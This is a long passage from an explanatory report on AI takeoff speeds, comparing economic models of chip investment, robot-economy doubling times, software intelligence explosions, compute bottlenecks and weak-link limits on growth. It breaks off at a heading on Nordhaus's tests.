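Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated this investment loop together with research on software and chips. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, a gap of four OOMs. Three factors multiply together to close it:

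effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Spending on the largest training run can rise quickly while that run takes up a growing share of the world's chips. After that, it can rise only as fast as total spending on chips. Davidson guessed that this total would double about every three years, based on the growth of semiconductor sales, the time needed to build a fab, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. AI speeds up the growth of chip spending by raising GDP. If economic growth rises from 3 to 7 percent a year, the growth of chip spending also rises by four percentage points.

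A simple calculation gave about eight years to cross the gap with human effort alone. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, where AI also did part of the research and other work, it took about five years. Across many simulations with varied assumptions, the median was three years, and the middle 80 percent of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about the size of the gap, which Davidson thought could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude.

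Larger chip budgets contribute only about half an OOM of the four in this model, because spending doubles every three years and so roughly triples in five. That assumed growth now looks too slow. Davidson also expected computation per dollar to double about every three years, at least at first, so new capacity would have doubled about every year and a half. By 2026 new AI capacity was doubling about every nine months. The comparison is rough, because some of the growth in AI chips may have come from fab space that used to make other chips.

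*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by Epoch AI, does not fix the growth of spending in advance. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary machinery, chips and research, so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The stock of compute Q follows

dQ/dt = I·H − 0.3·Q

where I is spending on chips at their ordinary price, H is the computing capacity that a dollar buys, and 30 percent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. H applies only to newly made chips, whereas better software improves every chip already in use. So even an excellent new design achieves little unless fabs can make a lot of it.

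Haste costs extra. If g is the capacity added in a year as a share of the stock, the average price of a chip in GATE is

((1 + a·g)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·g)

times the ordinary price. The constants a and χ describe how hard it is to expand the supply chain, and the model's builders consider values of χ above 2. Taking a = 1 and χ = 3 as an illustration, it costs 1.3 times the ordinary price to keep the stock constant, 2.3 times to double it every year and 3.6 times to quadruple it. Money can buy speed in this model, at a steadily worse rate.

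According to Epoch AI, the planner's investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times the level when the model came out, and economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion. They compare this with commitments, such as OpenAI's Stargate project, that came to $500 billion. The same settings gave economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

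They then added to the model uncertain investors, research whose benefits go partly to competitors, and displaced workers who cannot change jobs. Growth still reached 12 percent a year by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho admit they cannot fully explain why real investment is so far below the optimal level in the model. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the assumptions, not as its forecasts.

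Two of those assumptions matter most here. In GATE, any task can be automated once there is enough effective compute, and AI can then replace the worker without a robot, even in physical work such as bricklaying. In Davidson's model, by contrast, some tasks need physical equipment, so unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold, or fourfold according to the fuller *Takeoff speeds report*.

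The size of the economy also limits the investment loop. A 50-fold rise in spending is between five and six doublings. Once chips take a tenth of world output, spending on them can't grow much faster than the economy, and the economy can't grow very fast while people have to build and staff the factories. Keeping up the pace beyond that point requires robots to do this work.

### How fast a robot economy could double

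Binder estimates the speed from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from companion tables that list the buildings and equipment each industry uses. Binder uses these to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and everything they made was reinvested, a calculation that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

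Suppose an economy makes a single product, and that making a dollar's worth a year uses up 45 cents of materials and wears out 6 cents of equipment. That leaves 49 cents for expansion. If each dollar of yearly output needs 70 cents of buildings and equipment, capacity can grow at a rate of 0.49/0.70 = 0.7 a year, doubling in about twelve months. These numbers are invented, but the real tables give a similar result. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because there would be no workers to run many more factories.

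Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the complications one at a time. The figures below are for plants that run day and night, with normal downtime, using current production methods.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
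| Also delays before new equipment and buildings are useful | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots and chips has little effect on the doubling time because they pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour earns back its price in six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second row would be only a year and a half.

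An economy can double in less time than it takes to build a factory, because builders can work on many factories at once. If one set of factories produces three more sets in two years, there are four sets at the end, so the number has doubled twice. Binder calculates that an economy could still double in about a year and a half if buildings tied up capital for two years on average, which is roughly what four years of construction would do.

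Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the number of factories after a decade. The next table compares factories that double in number every two years, factories that double every year, and factories that double every year but start four years later.

| Year | Two-year doubling | One-year doubling | One-year doubling, four years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
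| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 64 |

If the first set of factories makes a million H100-equivalents a year, the slow factories make 32 million in year ten and the fast ones make just over a billion. The late starters catch up with the slow group in year eight. No group's growth rate increases after it starts.

A late start is realistic because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too few machine tools and hardly any autonomous robots. Binder finds that doubling electricity generation would take about four years after full automation, and doubling it again would take another two.

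AI computing capacity already grows faster than Binder's robot economy would, because the chip industry draws labour, materials and money from a much larger economy. Robot factories would matter more for keeping growth close to today's pace after those resources ran out than for speeding it up.

Other estimates are faster. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adapts production methods to robots and arrives at four to eight months. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also expect growth to accelerate, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before its growth rate doubles. In their equations, if the first doublings took a year each and that pattern never changed, the number of robots would become infinite after two to ten years.

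In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. They describe a progression from AI directing human workers, to self-reproducing machines, to manufacturing with atomic precision. Forethought also mentions fruit flies, whose population, and therefore number of brains, can double in days. These flies show that something that computes can reproduce quickly, but a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and nobody knows how to build a fab on the same principle.

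IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* describes how economic output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* supposes that the next change in growth will resemble the last few, and estimates that the economy would then double about every month. This is much weaker evidence than an inventory of what factories need, because there have been so few past transitions.

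### Ores, oil and sunlight

Mining is only about 1 percent of US output, so the cost of raw materials can rise a lot before it slows the rest of the economy. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. These increases would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Electronics manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose, but even a metal that makes up a tiny part of total cost can be hard to replace in a particular chip.

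Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. At 2030 costs, an economy running on solar power and batteries would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year and a nuclear one at 0.50, so either would double in about a year and a half. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. The reader who asked about gold and silver pointed out that this is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

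As a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued, energy also sets a minimum doubling time for factories that run on solar panels. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it and the machines it powers, the system cannot double in less than about eight months, however capable the robots are. This limit would allow yearly doublings, but weekly ones would require panels and machines that take far less energy to make.

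The final limits on Earth are sunlight and heat. Forethought allows five orders of magnitude for growth in chip production, or about 17 doublings, so a world that doubled its chips every year would reach that limit in about 17 years. GATE caps computing at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, the most that the most efficient conventional chips could do with 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A stock of 10 million H100-equivalents is nearly nine orders of magnitude below that cap. Forethought allows 11 orders of magnitude for better and more numerous chips combined. Either figure leaves room for decades of growth at anything like historical rates, but yearly doublings would use up that room much sooner.

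### Whether chips would lead the expansion

Binder's economy doubles almost everything industrial, and chips are a small part of it. At its fastest sustainable growth, construction makes up about 20 percent of output, machinery 17 percent, electronics 6 percent, robot manufacturing 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent. The visible boom would be in steel, cranes and machine tools. The growth rate would rise because of the automation of physical work in general, and chip factories would grow alongside everything else.

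However, a sector's small share of output is poor evidence that it will be easy to expand. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suspected that leading-edge chip production would be the main bottleneck, and that doubling it every year with current technology would be difficult. Binder answered that chips need only a small part of the economy's equipment, and that planners could make up for long lead times by expanding the sector more. The reader doubted that money could speed up such a complex industry that much, and thought the limit might appear at the fourth doubling if not the first.

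The input-output tables cannot settle this question because they measure how many dollars of equipment it takes to make a chip, but not how long engineers need to get a new lithography plant working. Binder acknowledged that data for a larger sector might hide a semiconductor bottleneck, and that growth could slow severely if AI needs a thousand times as much computing as a human brain.

Chips could thus determine the pace of growth at first, and again later if their production fell behind. In the early years the chip industry can grow much faster than everything else, because it is small and AI revenue pays for its expansion. Once its share of the economy stops rising, chip production grows with industry as a whole. But if fabs then multiplied more slowly than mines, power plants and robot bodies, the supply of chips would limit how many robots could be controlled. A third participant in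 the discussion suggested partly easing this limit by making more chips with older processes that do not need EUV. Such chips use more power for the same work, so this would reduce the demands on fabs but require more electricity.

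## The view that software can accelerate without more chips

Better software can go onto every chip a company already has, while a better chip design improves only new chips, which fabs produce gradually. Suppose that 30 million H100-equivalents are running and that fabs add 10 million a year. Software that does the same work with half the calculation would add the equivalent of another 30 million, or three years of fab output, as soon as engineers had tested and installed it.

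Some forecasters therefore regard chip production as secondary. They expect the software loop to run faster than the chip loops, because an improved AI can start on the next round of research almost at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers one company could run on its existing chips. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models write) a day, and a model generates about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If that amounts to a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's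 models.

### Chips that wait for software

Solomonoff and Moravec had argued that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI within a few decades. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would happen if software turned out to be the hard part.

If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They will have little left to run extra copies, so the AI workforce will at first grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the limit, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time researchers find them, there will be far more computing power than one copy needs. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang.

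For example, suppose a project can first afford the hardware for one human-level AI in year 0, and the cost of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready in year 0, the project starts with one copy and can run two after two years. If the software isn't ready until year 20, the project can run about a thousand copies on the first day with the same budget. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of the argument, concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. So even if software causes the acceleration, past chip production matters a great deal because it determines how many copies can start work at once.

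Sandberg did not think that more hardware would produce the software by itself. Since 1970, hardware had increased a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machines had not become more intelligent to anything like the same degree. He suspected that the key ideas have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably could not outdo 1,000 people working for ten. This could slow the software loop too, since millions of AI researchers might have to wait for the same sequence of ideas. Salamon (2011) partly answered this by arguing that AI software runs faster on faster hardware, which would shorten the thinking between one idea and the next but not the experiments.

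Developers now train their largest models on about as much computing power as they can afford, which resembles Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case. But some overhang exists even when hardware is the limit, because training a model takes far more calculation than running one copy of it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses 10^28 operations as an illustrative figure for training. A training run of that size that lasts about four months needs chips that do 10^21 operations per second. If one copy runs on 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, those chips can run a million copies as soon as training ends.

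### Whether each doubling comes sooner

A large AI workforce would make research faster, but progress keeps accelerating only if the software loop's returns to research, r, are above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means when AI does all AI research and nobody adds chips. If the first doubling of software takes a month and r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Even then, software would become about thirty times better in the first year, which is roughly as fast as AI now advances through software and hardware together.

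Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect results from several fields.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem) | 3.5 |
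| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, the crudest, divides a typical 28 percent yearly gain in efficiency by 7 percent yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Image recognition is the closest of these fields to modern AI, but its r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson think that r for AI software as a whole is currently between about 1 and 4. They lower that estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, and put the chance of a software explosion in such a world at 30 to 60 percent if people do not deliberately slow it down.

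Davidson and Houlden start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training, for example through fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy improvements | 1.7 |
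| Returns get worse as software improves, up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The conclusion depends on the first adjustment, which doubles r. Without it, r in the last line would be 0.6, and progress would fizzle out. The evidence for this adjustment comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The two adjustments for fixed hardware matter almost as much, since together they cut r by more than half.

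Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens if AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. In their median case, software progress at first becomes eight times as fast. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including gains from more computing power. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, software alone would have to make six years' worth of software progress to match three years of total progress.

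### A 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration with fixed amounts of computing power and human labour. In their calibration, this requires

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1.

They estimate the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same, which makes this factor 6.5 in the formula's units. The second factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point of capability must make AI research at least 15 percent more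 productive.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, 16 points would have made research more than nine times as productive.

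The 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. The engineers' figure also comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, and the other inputs were unchanged, the threshold would be about 7 percent and the loop would already be above it. If research input had instead grown fivefold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would be about 23 percent. The calculation is good evidence that the loop is within range of the threshold, but weaker evidence that the loop is still below it.

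Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The latest gains could be well above the 9 percent average, which would also result from, for example, a steady rise from 3 to 15 percent per point.

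A test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, is less encouraging for the software view. METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but further gains nearly stopped once an attempt had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

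According to Chan and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's records, AI wrote only a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Writing most of the code is still far from doing most of the research. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, an estimate Anthropic based partly on ratings by its own models. In the four-sector model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, even complete automation of software research would only just reach the threshold by itself. But if AI's share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every five months, automation could be complete soon.

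Software progress may accelerate without complete automation if AI's share of research rises fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes between the range of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency, meaning how much work it can do with a given number of chips. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow research down. If only the range of tasks grows, the same chips must be spread over more and more tasks. Both therefore have to improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks, well above 1, and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varies the inputs within their uncertainty, a software explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations. Better data on how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove almost half of the uncertainty about the outcome.

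Several of these estimates put the software loop close to the threshold. They agree partly because they draw on the same few studies of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle.

### Researchers and experiments

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models and the rest went into experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

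How much software can accelerate without more chips depends on whether researchers and chips are substitutes or complements. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and can run 100 experiments a month. If careful thinking can replace experiments, 200 researchers might learn nearly twice as much from the same 100 experiments, and the two inputs are substitutes. If every discovery takes one researcher and one experiment, the extra 100 researchers have nothing to do, and the inputs are perfect complements. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 for perfect complements, and inputs count as substitutes when it is above 1.

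The next table shows how much faster research becomes if labour increases while computing power stays fixed. It uses a standard economic formula in which both inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
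| 2.5 | 4.6 | 320 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, progress has a maximum speed that no number of AI researchers can exceed. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress would eventually slow down after approaching that maximum. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so their model has no such limit.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Over these years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per researcher.

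Whitfill and Wu estimated that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58, which would let software accelerate on existing chips. In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so each experiment takes more computing power as those runs grow. The estimated elasticity between researchers and the number of these large experiments was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the statistical error is large enough for the true value to be 0, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

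An invented example shows how the same purchases can lead to both answers. Suppose computing power becomes 10 times cheaper, the largest training runs become 400 times bigger, and a company buys 400 times as much computing power per researcher. In terms of raw compute, the company has responded very strongly to the lower price, with an elasticity of about 2.6. But each large experiment now costs 40 times as much, because it needs 400 times as much compute at a tenth of the price. The company still runs the same number of large experiments per researcher, so it hasn't replaced any of them with researchers, and the elasticity measured in large experiments is 0.

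Whitfill and Wu slightly prefer the second version and conclude that chips could seriously limit a software explosion. But they changed their minds only a little, because the data are poor. The employee counts include people who do no research. For research compute, they had only one reported ratio, which compared OpenAI's spending on research with its spending on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. They therefore effectively assumed a constant number of large experiments, but the second version requires measuring that number.

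### What better algorithms owe to larger scale

Past software progress also depended partly on chips. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the largest gains depended on scale. As a result, algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

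Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five per year since 2010. The next table uses a factor of 4.5 and shows, on a logarithmic scale, how much of the combined growth comes from algorithms.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Share of combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 21% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 38% |
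| 3 times | Pretraining, without regard to size | 42% |
| 3.5 times | All software improvements | 45% |
| 10 times | All software improvements | 60% |

Davidson and Houlden's assumption of half is within this range, though no fixed division is quite right if the gains depend on scale.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 1 to 100 makes the AI 100 times as capable. Raising it further has no effect until there are more chips.

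They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have developed algorithms for ever larger computers because they knew larger computers were coming. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small computers, as university laboratories already do. Past data cannot show how many such methods exist, since leading AI companies have not had to work with a fixed amount of computing power.

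### Ways around a shortage of chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an Epoch AI argument based on American factories, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is about 0.7. Applied to AI research, this figure would limit software progress to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers there were. Forethought finds any limit below ten times the present speed implausible, because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could remove errors before an experiment starts, choose more promising ideas, and stop failing experiments early. Factories have few comparable opportunities. The factory studies also measured the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

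A more fundamental reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If it doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the same chips can run, research speeds up even if the two inputs are perfect complements. This argument fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Better algorithms make those models more powerful for the same compute, but don't increase the number of large experiments that a company can run.

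Forethought doubts that such large experiments are necessary. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit for the world as a whole, but weaker evidence about the leading companies, which may have kept up by acquiring a growing share of the chips. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new one works at that scale.

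Training time is another obstacle, because the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of the gains in efficiency to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits within 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they fit within eight months. Gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the AI more capable, so progress accelerates less.

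Forethought's best guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would have little effect until AI had increased research labour by several orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### An experiment that could tell

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise and that new experiments are the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A company could do this more cheaply with AI researchers instead of human ones. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing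 power, or both.

An experiment to measure the elasticity would need large differences in labour. As the earlier table shows, ten times the labour makes research 2.4 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.71 and 3.2 times as fast with an elasticity of 1, and a real experiment could easily miss that difference. With a thousand times the labour, research is 4.9 times as fast with the lower elasticity and 32 times as fast with the higher one. AI makes such a comparison possible for the first time, since no company could hire a thousand times as many people.

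The experiment would also have to show whether researchers need to test ideas on large models. One group of teams would be limited to very small models, while another would have enough computing power for models near the largest size. The company would then try both groups' best ideas in a full-scale training run. If the ideas from small models worked just as well, and a thousand times the labour produced them about thirty times as fast, software could accelerate a long way on existing chips. If extra labour sped up research only a little, or the ideas failed at full scale, further progress would require more computing power. The company would need to repeat the test once its largest models were bigger, to see whether useful experiments also had to be bigger.

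## The view that the rest of the economy sets the pace

A company with a million AI engineers would still need building sites, permits, materials and customers, which no amount of computation can replace. Many growth economists therefore expect the inputs that AI improves least to limit how fast the economy grows, however fast chips and software advance. AI researchers face a similar limit when they have to wait for experiments, but this one applies to the whole economy.

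### Weak links

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, tend to grow as a share. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They describe output as depending on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the least productive tasks limit output and growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

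An imaginary economy with only two tasks, calculation and construction, shows how strong the effect can be. Both tasks are equally important, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, so a lot of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. Total output is then

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

where X₁ is the amount of calculation and X₂ the amount of construction. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. Now calculation becomes a thousand times cheaper, and the same resources deliver 1,000 units of it. Output rises to 2/(0.001 + 1), or 1.998.

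| Calculation | Construction | Total output | Calculation's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.998 | 0.1% |
| unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3.99 | 0.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. After the thousandfold improvement, unlimited calculation would raise output by only another 0.1 percent, while doubling construction would double it. Calculation has become so plentiful that its share of income collapses.

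The example leaves out workers changing jobs. If people who used to do calculations could work in construction instead, output would rise 3.8-fold, with a limit of 4-fold. Cheap computing therefore raises output more if the workers it frees can move to the remaining tasks.

The same question affects a calculation in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

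(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ at 0.3, partly because most studies find that machines and workers are poor substitutes. The next table uses that value. Its last column extends the formula by letting all the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks without losing any productivity.

| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | Output if freed resources stay idle | Output if they all move |
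|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| Half of all labour, the cognitive half | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.8 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The second row is the most relevant to AI that can do any job on a computer but has no robots. For such a technology, a 19 percent gain would be small and an 80 percent gain would be large, although accountants and programmers could not all become equally good electricians and nurses. Either gain would happen only once. The result also depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.75 and resources left idle, output in the second row would rise 3.4-fold, and with σ at 1 it would have no limit.

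### Half a century of cheaper computing

Economists can test this argument against the long history of computing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to maintain 2 percent growth. If so, AI could be very important without changing the growth rate.

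In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as Solow's paradox. According to the growth accountants David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from the mid-1970s to 1995 and by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. In earlier work, Oliner and Sichel attributed about two thirds of the late-1990s increase in productivity growth to making and using computers and related technology. After 2004 growth fell back to about 1.5 percent a year. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that information technology still contributed significantly to growth, but less than it had from 1995 to 2004.

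*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that information technology supplied more than a third of all productivity improvement since 1974. This is a large contribution from one technology, but it took an enormous increase in computing power. If output per hour grew by 2 percent a year for fifty years and computing supplied a third of that growth, computing raised output per hour by about 40 percent. If computing power grew a hundred-million-fold over the same period, it doubled between 26 and 27 times, and each doubling added a little over 1 percent to output per hour. At that rate, computing power that doubled every nine months would add less than two percentage points to yearly growth.

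The share of income that goes to computing also fits the weak-link argument. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Companies used far more computing, but its price fell faster than its use grew, as happened with calculation in the two-task economy.

A delay may explain part of Solow's paradox. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) drew on the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification, which American factories completed only in the 1940s. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and methods around them. The surge of the late 1990s could be a similar delayed gain, and the gains from AI could also arrive long after the chips. But a delay explains the slowdown after 2004 less well, since chips kept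 improving and companies already knew how to use them.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they already did grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. This improvement mattered so much because machines kept taking over more of the work. If companies had given machines no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) would not have happened.

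These figures depend on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate which ones machines did in each decade. Its answers imply that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, which makes the historical argument much weaker.

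### Nordhaus's tests

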